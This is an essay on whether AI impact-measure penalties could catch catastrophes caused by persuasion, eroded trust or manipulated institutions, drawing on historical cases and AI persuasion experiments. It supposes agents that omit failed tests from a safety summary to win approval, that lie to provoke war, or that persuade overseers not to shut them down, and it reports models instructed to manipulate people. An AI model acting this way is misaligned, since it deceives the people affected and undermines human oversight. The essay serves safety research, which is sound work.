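# Catastrophes through persuasion, false information and manipulated institutions, and whether AI impact measures can detect them

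## What impact measures are, and the harms in question

An impact measure is a number that estimates how much an artificial agent's action changes the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward, so a large change lowers the reward even if nobody thought to forbid it. The idea comes from AI safety research, and it is attractive because it might keep a powerful system from causing a disaster before anyone has managed to write down what people value. The standard examples are physical, such as broken vases and boxes stuck in corners. But disasters can also begin with changes in what people believe, whom they trust and how their institutions make decisions, and it is much less clear that an impact measure would detect those changes.

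### An agent, a reward and a vase

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from a score. A state is a description of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action, which leads to a new state, and the reward function, a rule written by the designers, assigns a number to the result. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

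*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward and even a tiny gain on the task would favor doing so. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the list of things to protect has no natural end.

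Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that when a robot breaks a vase in its path, the damage is a side effect because the robot could have done its task by going around the vase.

Impact measures penalise change in general, even though some changes are welcome. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer. That is plausible for furniture but less so for beliefs, because people hold many false beliefs, which good teachers routinely change.

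### The general formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one form. Slightly simplified, it reads:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified, which covers the task and any prohibitions the designer thought to include. The formula compares the outcome with the baseline bₜ, usually the state that would follow if the agent did nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number. Lambda (λ), which is zero or larger, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

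The baseline is meant to separate what the agent did from what would have happened anyway. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state will resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other agents. Comparing with inaction avoids this, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The choice of baseline also determines whether an agent is penalized for what people do after it has persuaded them.

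The deviation measure defines what a change is. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can no longer reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much the agent's own ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of λ. Suppose the direct path earns the robot 10 and the detour earns 9, while d is 5 if the vase breaks and 1 if only the box has moved. At λ = 0, the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. At λ = 1, the direct path nets 5 and the detour nets 8, so the robot takes the detour. At λ = 10, the detour nets −1, so the robot does best by standing still, which earns 0 and deviates by 0. The robot does its job and spares the vase only when λ is between 0.25 and 9.

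In practice nobody knows that range beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early version of the formula, U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the penalty and μ corresponds to λ. They capped u but not R, so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact. Even so, they warned that a designer might lower μ through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and then skip the safe range and reach a dangerous setting on the next step.

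A simpler limit on λ, and one that matters more for persuasion, is that it only multiplies d. If d is zero for an act, no value of λ will penalize it. If d is the same for a harmful act and a harmless one, raising λ increases both penalties by the same amount.

### Leaving human values out

A value-agnostic measure is one that designers can define without using information about what people want or think is good. Counting reachable states appears to qualify, but a program that learned from people's ratings of harm does not. The main reason to make the measure value-agnostic is redundancy. Designers want the penalty as a backup in case they fail to give the AI good values, and a penalty based on the same learned values would likely fail too. Krakovna described the research to AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", since human values are complicated and a general heuristic such as low impact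 might be easier to capture.

In the same interview she doubted that a measure could be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to another researcher, Rohin Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, even though the splash is the same in both cases.

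Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI therefore favours a reaction that produces little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic, over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ, the weight on the penalty, does not help, because a high value leaves the plant idle and a low value may let it release poison.

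*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats an argument on a larger scale. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

Krakovna responded that being value-agnostic is not very important. Designers could put some information about human preferences into the description of the state, or into the weights on the different options, and might still get a reward function that people find easier to interpret. She was not certain that this would be easier than teaching an AI human values outright.

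The bucket and plant examples are less forceful if the designer only wants the penalty to block catastrophes and is willing to let small side effects pass. A catastrophe here means a vast and hardly reversible loss, as judged by the people affected. This definition refers to values, but it is used to evaluate the measure from outside and need not appear in the formula. Under this limited aim, the robot may break the vase and spill the bucket, but it may not turn the Earth into paperclips, as the paperclip maximiser of the well-known thought experiment does because its goal mentions nothing else.

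Some researchers would find it too modest to aim only at preventing catastrophes. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that side effects range from mild to safety-critical, and hold that significant ones short of catastrophe are equally important to address as AI spreads. That seems right for the makers of ordinary products. Still, a penalty that reliably prevented catastrophes would be well worth having, even if it did nothing to prevent minor harms such as broken vases.

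The limited aim assumes that catastrophes are large in whatever quantity d measures. This is hard to doubt in the paperclip case. The argument about orbits shows how the assumption can fail even for physical harm, if d measures the wrong quantity. The assumption needs a separate argument when the harm works through people's minds.

### Harm that works through people

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or chooses through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. The invented cases below illustrate three ways either could lead to catastrophe.

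Harm through *shifted beliefs* occurs when people come to hold a false belief, or give up a true one, and act accordingly. For example, an agent might convince a government that its neighbour is about to attack, or convince a population during an epidemic that the vaccine is poison.

*Lost trust* can do harm even if nobody believes any particular falsehood. If forged recordings and invented experts become common enough, people may start to discount genuine ones too. The damage stays hidden until someone needs to be believed, for example when officials issue an accurate flood warning and people ignore it.

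*Corrupted decision processes.* A decision process is how a court, an agency, an electorate or a review board reaches a binding choice. An agent might corrupt one by persuading very few people. For example, it might leave two failed tests out of a safety summary for a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. Five members of a review board read the summary, and the board grants the laboratory a licence. The licence puts everyone living nearby at risk, even though public opinion has not changed.

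In practice, the routes would overlap, and all of them can start from an ordinary task with an incomplete goal. An agent rewarded for getting a project approved may get approval faster by writing a misleading summary, much as the robot crosses the room faster by knocking over the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that communication is difficult for an impact measure to handle. If the penalty covers the AI's messages, almost any useful answer incurs a large penalty, because people might report and comment on the mere fact that the AI did something, and that fact might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. They considered exempting the content of the message from the penalty. The penalty would then still block other routes of influence and confine the risk to the message, which they say can still be very dangerous. The exemption would cover nearly everything done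 by an agent whose whole job is to talk to people.

### Delayed and absent footprints

The physical footprint of an act is the amount it changes material things such as objects, bodies and resources. Every act has one. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that anything an agent does or leaves undone rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. A harm's footprint therefore matters only if it is large enough to stand out from the differences that any act makes.

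When an agent tells a lie that starts a war, the material change that day is some text on a screen, but a year later there are ruined cities. A measure of material change could in principle detect this delayed harm by forecasting it. Lindner and colleagues explain that forecasting is necessary under a stepwise inaction baseline, because that baseline starts afresh at every step and so ignores what the agent did earlier. The penalty for a delayed effect therefore has to come from simulating the future at the moment of the action. Naiff and Goel add that the simulation must run long enough to include the effect. Simulating the effects of a lie also requires a model of who will believe it and what they will then do, rather than the mechanics needed for a falling vase.

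In a different kind of case, a society can no longer correct its errors. Suppose years of tailored persuasion have left a country where newspapers appear and elections take place, but no evidence can dislodge the prevailing view or the people who govern by it. Nothing has been physically destroyed, the harvest comes in and the trains run. Materially, this country may differ from a healthier version of itself no more than two ordinary futures differ from each other. But its people have lost the ability to find out that something is wrong and change it, and by their own standards that loss may be as grave as a war.

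Such a country might later suffer a famine that it could otherwise have avoided, in which case the large physical effect was only delayed. If it doesn't, looking further ahead would not help, because there is no large physical effect to find.

Naiff and Goel argue that an impact measure may track something nobody cares about for its own sake, provided that large changes in it go together with changes in things people do care about. Their example is the moon, whose disappearance would count as a high impact because of its knock-on effects. Physical change can stand in for harm in the same way. This works for the war if the forecast is good enough, but it may fail altogether for the country that cannot correct itself.

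### Three tests

Whether a given measure could stop harms like these comes down to three tests.

Whether the measure changes at all depends first on what the description of the state contains. If it lists objects and their positions but not beliefs, d may stay at or near zero at the moment the agent tells a lie. Even a reading above zero may not reflect the size of the harm. Amodei and colleagues discuss empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

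**Does it change more than for harmless acts?** Suppose a true leaflet and a false one each reach a million readers and change the same number of minds. If d is the same for both, designers cannot use it to block the false one without also blocking the true one. For the limited aim, a measure need not rank small harms correctly, but it must score catastrophic acts higher than useful ones such as teaching, medical advice and honest reporting.

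In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which leads the voter to choose Alice over Bob and decides a very close election. They hold that this should not count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung the vote, and they propose counting only changes that are predictable in advance. That seems right for the breakfast. But an agent that knew which voters were undecided, and which falsehood would move each of them, could bring about the same result on purpose, and an impact measure would have to penalize that far more than serving the apricots.

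An impact penalty can restrain an agent only if it applies while the agent is still choosing what to do. If an AI tells a lie that starts a war, a measure that rises only when troops cross the border rises too late to deter the lie. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise a version of this problem in one of their own proposals. It compares the likely values of a vast number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, with and without the AI. An extremely powerful AI that had gained control of the world could set all of these to whatever values it needed, so the measure has to detect the AI before it begins making sweeping changes. A late rise might still alert human overseers, who could switch the agent off, but an agent that works by persuasion may already have changed the overseers' minds.

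## How a change of belief can end in disaster

An agent that lies to a government, or leaves two failed tests out of a safety summary, does its damage through other people. This requires four steps: someone receives a message, comes to believe something different, makes a different decision as a result, and that decision causes a loss that is physical or hard to reverse. If the message convinces nobody, or convinces only people who would have acted the same way anyway, it causes no such loss.

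When each stage depends only on the one before it, the risk that the message adds is a product of three numbers:

added risk = Δb × Δd × Δl

Here Δb is how much the message raises the chance that someone holds the belief, Δd is how much the belief raises the chance of the decision, and Δl is how much the decision raises the chance of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister has a 10% chance of believing that an attack is coming, and a forged report raises it to 40%. Believing it raises the chance that he mobilises the army from 5% to 55%, and mobilising raises the chance of war from 2% to 42%. The forgery then adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or six percentage points, to the risk of war. If the war would kill 100,000 people, the forgery adds 6,000 expected deaths.

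The formula has no term for the length of the message or the number of its readers. A small message can have a large effect when one person decides for many, when people act on what they expect others to do, or when a safeguard works only as long as people trust it. There are historical cases of each, though the evidence is uneven. Doubts about a case usually concern one step in the sequence from message to disaster.

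### When a few people decide for everyone

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarrelling over whether a relative of the Prussian king should take the vacant Spanish throne. The relative withdrew, but on 13 July the French ambassador approached King Wilhelm I at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to consent to such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. An aide telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, and let him decide whether to tell the press.

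Bismarck invented nothing, but he cut roughly a hundred words from the telegram, about half its length, before releasing it. The shorter text, which historians call the Ems Dispatch, leaves out that the king had sent the ambassador word confirming the relative's withdrawal, so the king appears to have turned the ambassador away with an insult. France declared war on 19 July, a decision that rested mainly with an emperor and a handful of ministers in Paris. The war killed well over 100,000 soldiers.

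Historians disagree about how much of the war to blame on the telegram. The French government had already escalated the dispute by demanding a promise after it got what it wanted, and its ambassador's calmer reports had also reached Paris. Much of the story about the editing comes from memoirs Bismarck wrote decades later, in which he had good reason to exaggerate his own role. In terms of the formula, Δd may have been small, because ministers who were already leaning towards war may have needed only a pretext. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the newspapers had printed the full text, so the case shows that a very small edit can contribute to a very large decision, but not how much it contributed.

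A procedure can also invite comments from millions of people while leaving the decision to very few. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. US agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations. An investigation by New York's Attorney General found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

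The New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments* reports a forensic investigation of tens of thousands of internal emails and planning documents, along with bank records, invoices and the comment data. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* recounts that about 8.5 million of the comments came from a secret campaign for repeal run by the largest broadband companies, and that a single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million opposing it. The broadband companies had hired "lead generators", firms that collect names and signatures for a fee. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) puts the bill at more than $4 million, or about 50 cents a comment. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and Law&Crime quotes their conclusion that they had not found that the companies violated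 New York law.

The fake comments probably did not change the decision. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, already favoured repeal, and the commission voted for it three to two along party lines. There were also millions of fakes on each side. A law review article, *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, goes further and argues that the alarm is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of this kind of rulemaking. An agency has to address the arguments in the comments rather than count them as votes, so a million copies of one argument give it no more to address than one copy would.

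That seems right about the repeal, but it is less reassuring about the procedure. If arguments are what count, an effective attack would supply new and plausible ones, perhaps with invented evidence, under names that pass verification. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier note that investigators caught the 2017 fakes because they were fairly crude, and warn that AI can generate genuine-seeming comments in bulk. The eighteen million fake comments apparently didn't change any commissioner's mind, but the vote was three to two, so changing one mind in the majority would have reversed the result.

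### When people act on what they expect others to do

People often join a bank run, a boycott or a riot only once enough others have joined. Suppose a bank has 100 customers. One will withdraw her savings once one other customer has, the next once two others have, and so on up to 99. The hundredth would not withdraw whatever the others did. Nobody withdraws at first, because the other 99 are all waiting for someone else to do so. Then a false rumour convinces the hundredth customer, and only her, that the bank is failing. She withdraws, then the customer who was waiting for one other, then the one who was waiting for two, until all 100 accounts are empty.

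If the customer who would have followed after five withdrawals waits for six instead, the run stops at five people. The same rumour still changes one person's mind, but the damage is a twentieth as large because another customer, who never heard the rumour, waits for one more withdrawal. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) traces formal models of this kind back to Mark Granovetter's work in 1978. He studies the genocide in Rwanda, the case in which researchers have tried hardest to measure the effect of a broadcast.

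Between April and July 1994, the Rwandan army, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A radio station founded by Hutu extremists, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi. It had two transmitters, one of 1,000 watts on a mountain in the northwest and one of 100 watts in the capital, Kigali.

Comparing places where people could and could not hear RTLM would mislead if the station had aimed its signal at areas that were already more violent. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using differences in reception caused by hills. Whether a ridge stands between a village and a transmitter is close to chance, after accounting for the village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and its district. He used software designed for radio engineers to predict reception in 1,065 villages, and compared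 it with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 432,000 for violence as individuals.

Full radio coverage of a village was associated with 62–69% more prosecutions than no coverage. Most villages had very little coverage, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation, or 51,000 people, to the station. For militia participation, the figure is 29%. He estimates that the broadcasts led to about 6,000 extra militia prosecutions in the villages that could hear them and about 16,000 through spillover into nearby villages. Militia violence hardly rose with coverage at low levels, then climbed sharply past a certain point. This pattern is consistent with men joining when they thought others would, although the margins of error are wide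 and he accepts that other readings are possible.

Reception of Radio Rwanda, the other national station, which was much less extreme, had no significant effect on prosecutions, so the result is hard to attribute to radio in general. He also tentatively estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but this assumes that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The United States decided against jamming RTLM's signal, which the Department of Defense had estimated would cost about $4 million.

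The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier been more sceptical. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, randomly sampled in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, often an official or a group of violent men who came to the house. Straus also found that the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, when most of the killing was over. He concludes that RTLM's effect was real but marginal.

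The survey carries some weight, since men imprisoned for genocide might be expected to blame the radio if they could. It is also compatible with the spillover estimate, because a man recruited by his neighbour will truthfully say that the radio did not incite him, even if it incited the neighbour. Those who told Straus that radio did incite them were more likely to have led attacks, although he cautions that they may already have been extremists. Only four of the 34 transcripts he had are known to come from the first month, so there is little record of what RTLM broadcast when the timing mattered most.

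In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) makes a different criticism, that reception is a poor measure of who listened. About 34% of households owned a radio, while only about 20% of people had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. People in the region carry radios to the fields, which in Rwanda often lie on slopes where the signal is better, and they pass on what they hear. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told a crowd what RTLM had broadcast.

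Danning then tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. He repeatedly split the villages at random, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of them, and used it to predict violence in the rest. Given two villages, the model identified the one with more violence 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% of the time without it.

This weakens confidence in the figure of 10%, but it does not show that the broadcasts had no effect, and Danning does not claim that it does. He counts only 104 of the 1,065 villages with reception over at least half their area, so even a strong effect in those places would barely help to rank two villages picked at random. And if people in villages without a signal listened on a hillside or heard the news second-hand, comparing villages could understate RTLM's influence as easily as overstate it. A more worrying possibility is that reception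 is correlated with some other feature of the terrain that also affected the violence. Ruling that out would require better listening data. The two sceptics and Yanagizawa-Drott all accept that the station had some effect and that much of the recruiting happened face to face.

### When a safeguard depends on trust

Vaccination, banking and flood warnings work only if people cooperate, and a small drop in cooperation can change the results abruptly. Suppose a child with a certain disease would infect five others if nobody were immune (the numbers are again invented). With 82% of children immune, each case leads to 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. If a rumour puts four parents in a hundred off vaccinating, immunity falls to 78%, each case leads to 5 × 0.22 = 1.1 new ones, and the outbreak grows.

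In 2011 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) damaged this kind of trust in Pakistan by using a vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. It suspected that he was living in a compound in the city of Abbottabad, and it wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his late sister's. A Pakistani doctor working for the agency hired low-ranking health workers, who did not know the purpose, to vaccinate children against hepatitis B. They started in a poor part of the city, then moved to the suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme on 11 July.

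The Pakistani Taliban immediately used the story to accuse health workers of spying for the CIA and to claim that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s, as Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann write in a summary for the Cato Institute, but the news made their accusations more believable.

To estimate the damage, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born too early for the news to affect their vaccinations with children born later. Other changes in Pakistan in those years could also have affected vaccination, so they also compared districts where Islamist parties had won many votes with districts where those parties had won few, reasoning that parents where Islamist support was high were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims. If vaccination rates in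 both kinds of district would otherwise have followed the same trend, an extra fall where Islamist support was high reflects the news and the propaganda. They found no sign that the trends had been diverging beforehand.

Vaccination rates fell by 23–39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. Vaccination drives had not become less intense in the districts with high support, so the change seems to have come from parents rather than a shortage of vaccine. The fall was larger for girls, which fits a rumour about sterilising girls. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor. A rise of one standard deviation in Islamist support went with 0.8 more polio cases per district, an increase about equal to the district average.

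These figures compare districts with one another, so they do not give the fall for Pakistan as a whole. They also do not separate the effect of the revelation from that of the Taliban's campaign, which would have had much less material to use without the revelation. The newspaper report was true, which is a difficulty for anyone trying to detect harmful persuasion. The CIA's deception did its main damage to public health when people found out about it, and the false claims that followed were credible because the deception had really happened. The vaccine was apparently real, so anyone watching only the physical side of the operation would have seen health workers immunising children.

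### How hard people are to persuade

None of these four cases was a global catastrophe. The worst was a genocide in one country, and most of it would probably have happened without the radio station. The fake comments seem to have changed nothing. All four cases are famous because something dramatic happened around them, and nobody keeps a list of the forgeries and rumours that people ignored. The cases can show how a belief leads to disaster, but we can learn very little from them about how often this happens.

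There is also good evidence that persuasion usually fails. According to Danning, *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), a review of research from psychology and the social sciences by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, found that propaganda is much less effective than policymakers, and even some scholars, have long assumed. Propaganda tends to work on people who are already inclined to agree with it. Danning describes a study of Nazi radio which found that broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been low. In Rwanda, RTLM had less effect where more people had been to primary school.

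Mercier made a similar case about generative AI with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false content is already plentiful and few people want it, so making it easier to produce would make little difference. Others can now compare this prediction with experiments on AI persuasion. Societies also correct mistakes. An attorney general exposed the fake comments. After the deans of twelve schools of public health protested to President Obama, the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

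The finding that propaganda works mainly on the predisposed is a strong argument against the idea that an agent could talk a whole population into anything. The argument is weaker where few people decide, because research on persuasion mostly concerns averages over many people, and averages are a poor guide to how a particular minister or a review board of five will respond. If an agent needs only one signature, the same finding suggests how to get it. The agent can look for an official who is already inclined to sign, or wait until the official is.

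In 1870 the French ministers went to war despite having their ambassador's own account. Decision-makers ought to be harder to fool than the public, since they have advisers, rival sources and time to check, but Danning suggests that in a crisis, dismissing a threat that may be real can look like the worse mistake. He also points out that propaganda can increase violence without changing anyone's opinion of the victims, by signalling to people who already want to attack them that the authorities will not punish it. General scepticism doesn't protect against such a signal, particularly when it is accurate, as it was in Rwanda.

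Correcting a false belief takes time, and most of the killing in Rwanda took place within about a month. It also takes somebody whom people still believe. In Pakistan, doctors and vaccinators were the obvious people to answer the rumour about sterilisation, but the CIA's scheme had discredited them. A promise from the White House was unlikely to reassure parents who had just learned that the last American-backed vaccination campaign was a cover for spying. The problem would be worse in a country that had slowly lost its trusted newspapers, courts and experts, because each new error would be harder to correct than the one before.

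## How far AI systems can move beliefs, trust and official decisions

The historical cases don't show how much an AI system could add to what a radio station or a minister-president could already do. Experiments now partly answer this. Most measure how much a message changes people's beliefs, which is the first step towards a disaster. Fewer measure whether people then act on those beliefs, and none can ethically test the loss that could result.

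### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 adults, who were recruited through an online survey platform and paid. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

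The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts. Their strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved agreement 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points for the AI.

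| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who began opposed to the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The 13-point shift does not measure the share of people who changed sides.

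The debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved so little that it could have been chance. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words every minute and a half. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver, and might be smaller in a committee hearing, where everyone gets the same few minutes to speak.

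In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased giving by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This is better evidence than a rating because the money was real, but the sums were small and few people oppose the cause.

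The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers found no remaining effect of either the AI or the human persuaders.

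This is less reassuring when people act before the effect fades. The charity kept the donations even after the donors' generosity returned to normal. A vote or a declaration of war is also hard to reverse after the belief behind it has faded.

### True claims and false ones

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes some AI persuaders more effective than others. It had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

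Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The researchers also trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, and an actor with modest resources could do the same.

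An automated fact-checker, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more true than false. But methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

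The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this, since true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

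The invented leaflets, one true and one false, which changed the same number of minds, are fairly realistic. An impact measure that penalised the size of a belief change would have treated the accurate and the inaccurate conversations much alike. It would also have penalised some plainly useful conversations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect that was still there two months later.

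### Manipulation on purpose

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does more damage when told to manipulate. The researchers, mainly from Google DeepMind, used the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. A second talked to a model that had the same goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. The comparison group read one-sided information cards.

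With the instructions, 30.3% of the AI's replies in conversations about public policy contained a tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% without them. But the instructions made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about policy or agreed to sign a petition. The AI did better than the cards with or without the instructions.

Results differed in other fields. On investment, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, and more participants put their own bonus into the strategy they had chosen. On food supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and neither version made people significantly more likely to spend money or ask for advice. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but may not have caused it.

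These results concern the second step towards disaster, from belief to decision. Beliefs sometimes moved without action following, so researchers cannot assume that a change in opinion produces a proportional change in behaviour. The results also cover only immediate effects, and the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the stakes low because causing participants real harm would be indefensible.

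Rules against manipulative tactics might therefore limit persuasion less than one would hope, because the version that used far fewer of these tactics persuaded people about policy just as well. The rules would still protect people from being treated badly, which is worth doing for its own sake.

### Trust in true evidence

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for one way forgeries can weaken trust in genuine evidence. Once people know that recordings can be forged, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake and so benefit from forgeries that other people made.

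Early experiments found some signs of this wider doubt. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a Barack Obama deepfake, a video made or altered by AI. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. In two experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos but made them more likely to dismiss real ones.

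Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians can regain support by calling true stories misinformation, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it didn't reduce participants' trust in the media generally.

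That last result is evidence against a general collapse of trust, at least after a single false denial. The finding about video may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and people might now find reasonable an excuse that sounded absurd at the time.

Work from 2026 suggests that people can no longer settle disputes over whether a video is real by looking at it. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports no reliable difference between real and fake videos in viewers' answers, neurophysiological signals or eye movements. This does not prove that there is no difference, but viewers also took longer to judge better fakes. In three studies reported in *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found that visual distortions and deepfake artefacts can make a video less credible. If viewers judge by picture quality, they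 may accept a polished forgery and doubt a genuine recording from a cheap phone.

Warning labels help only a little. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which warnings raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. The experiment by Ternovski and his colleagues suggests that an agent could make people doubt true evidence by accurately telling them how good fakes have become. This could make harm to trust harder to detect.

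### Comments, reviews and signatures

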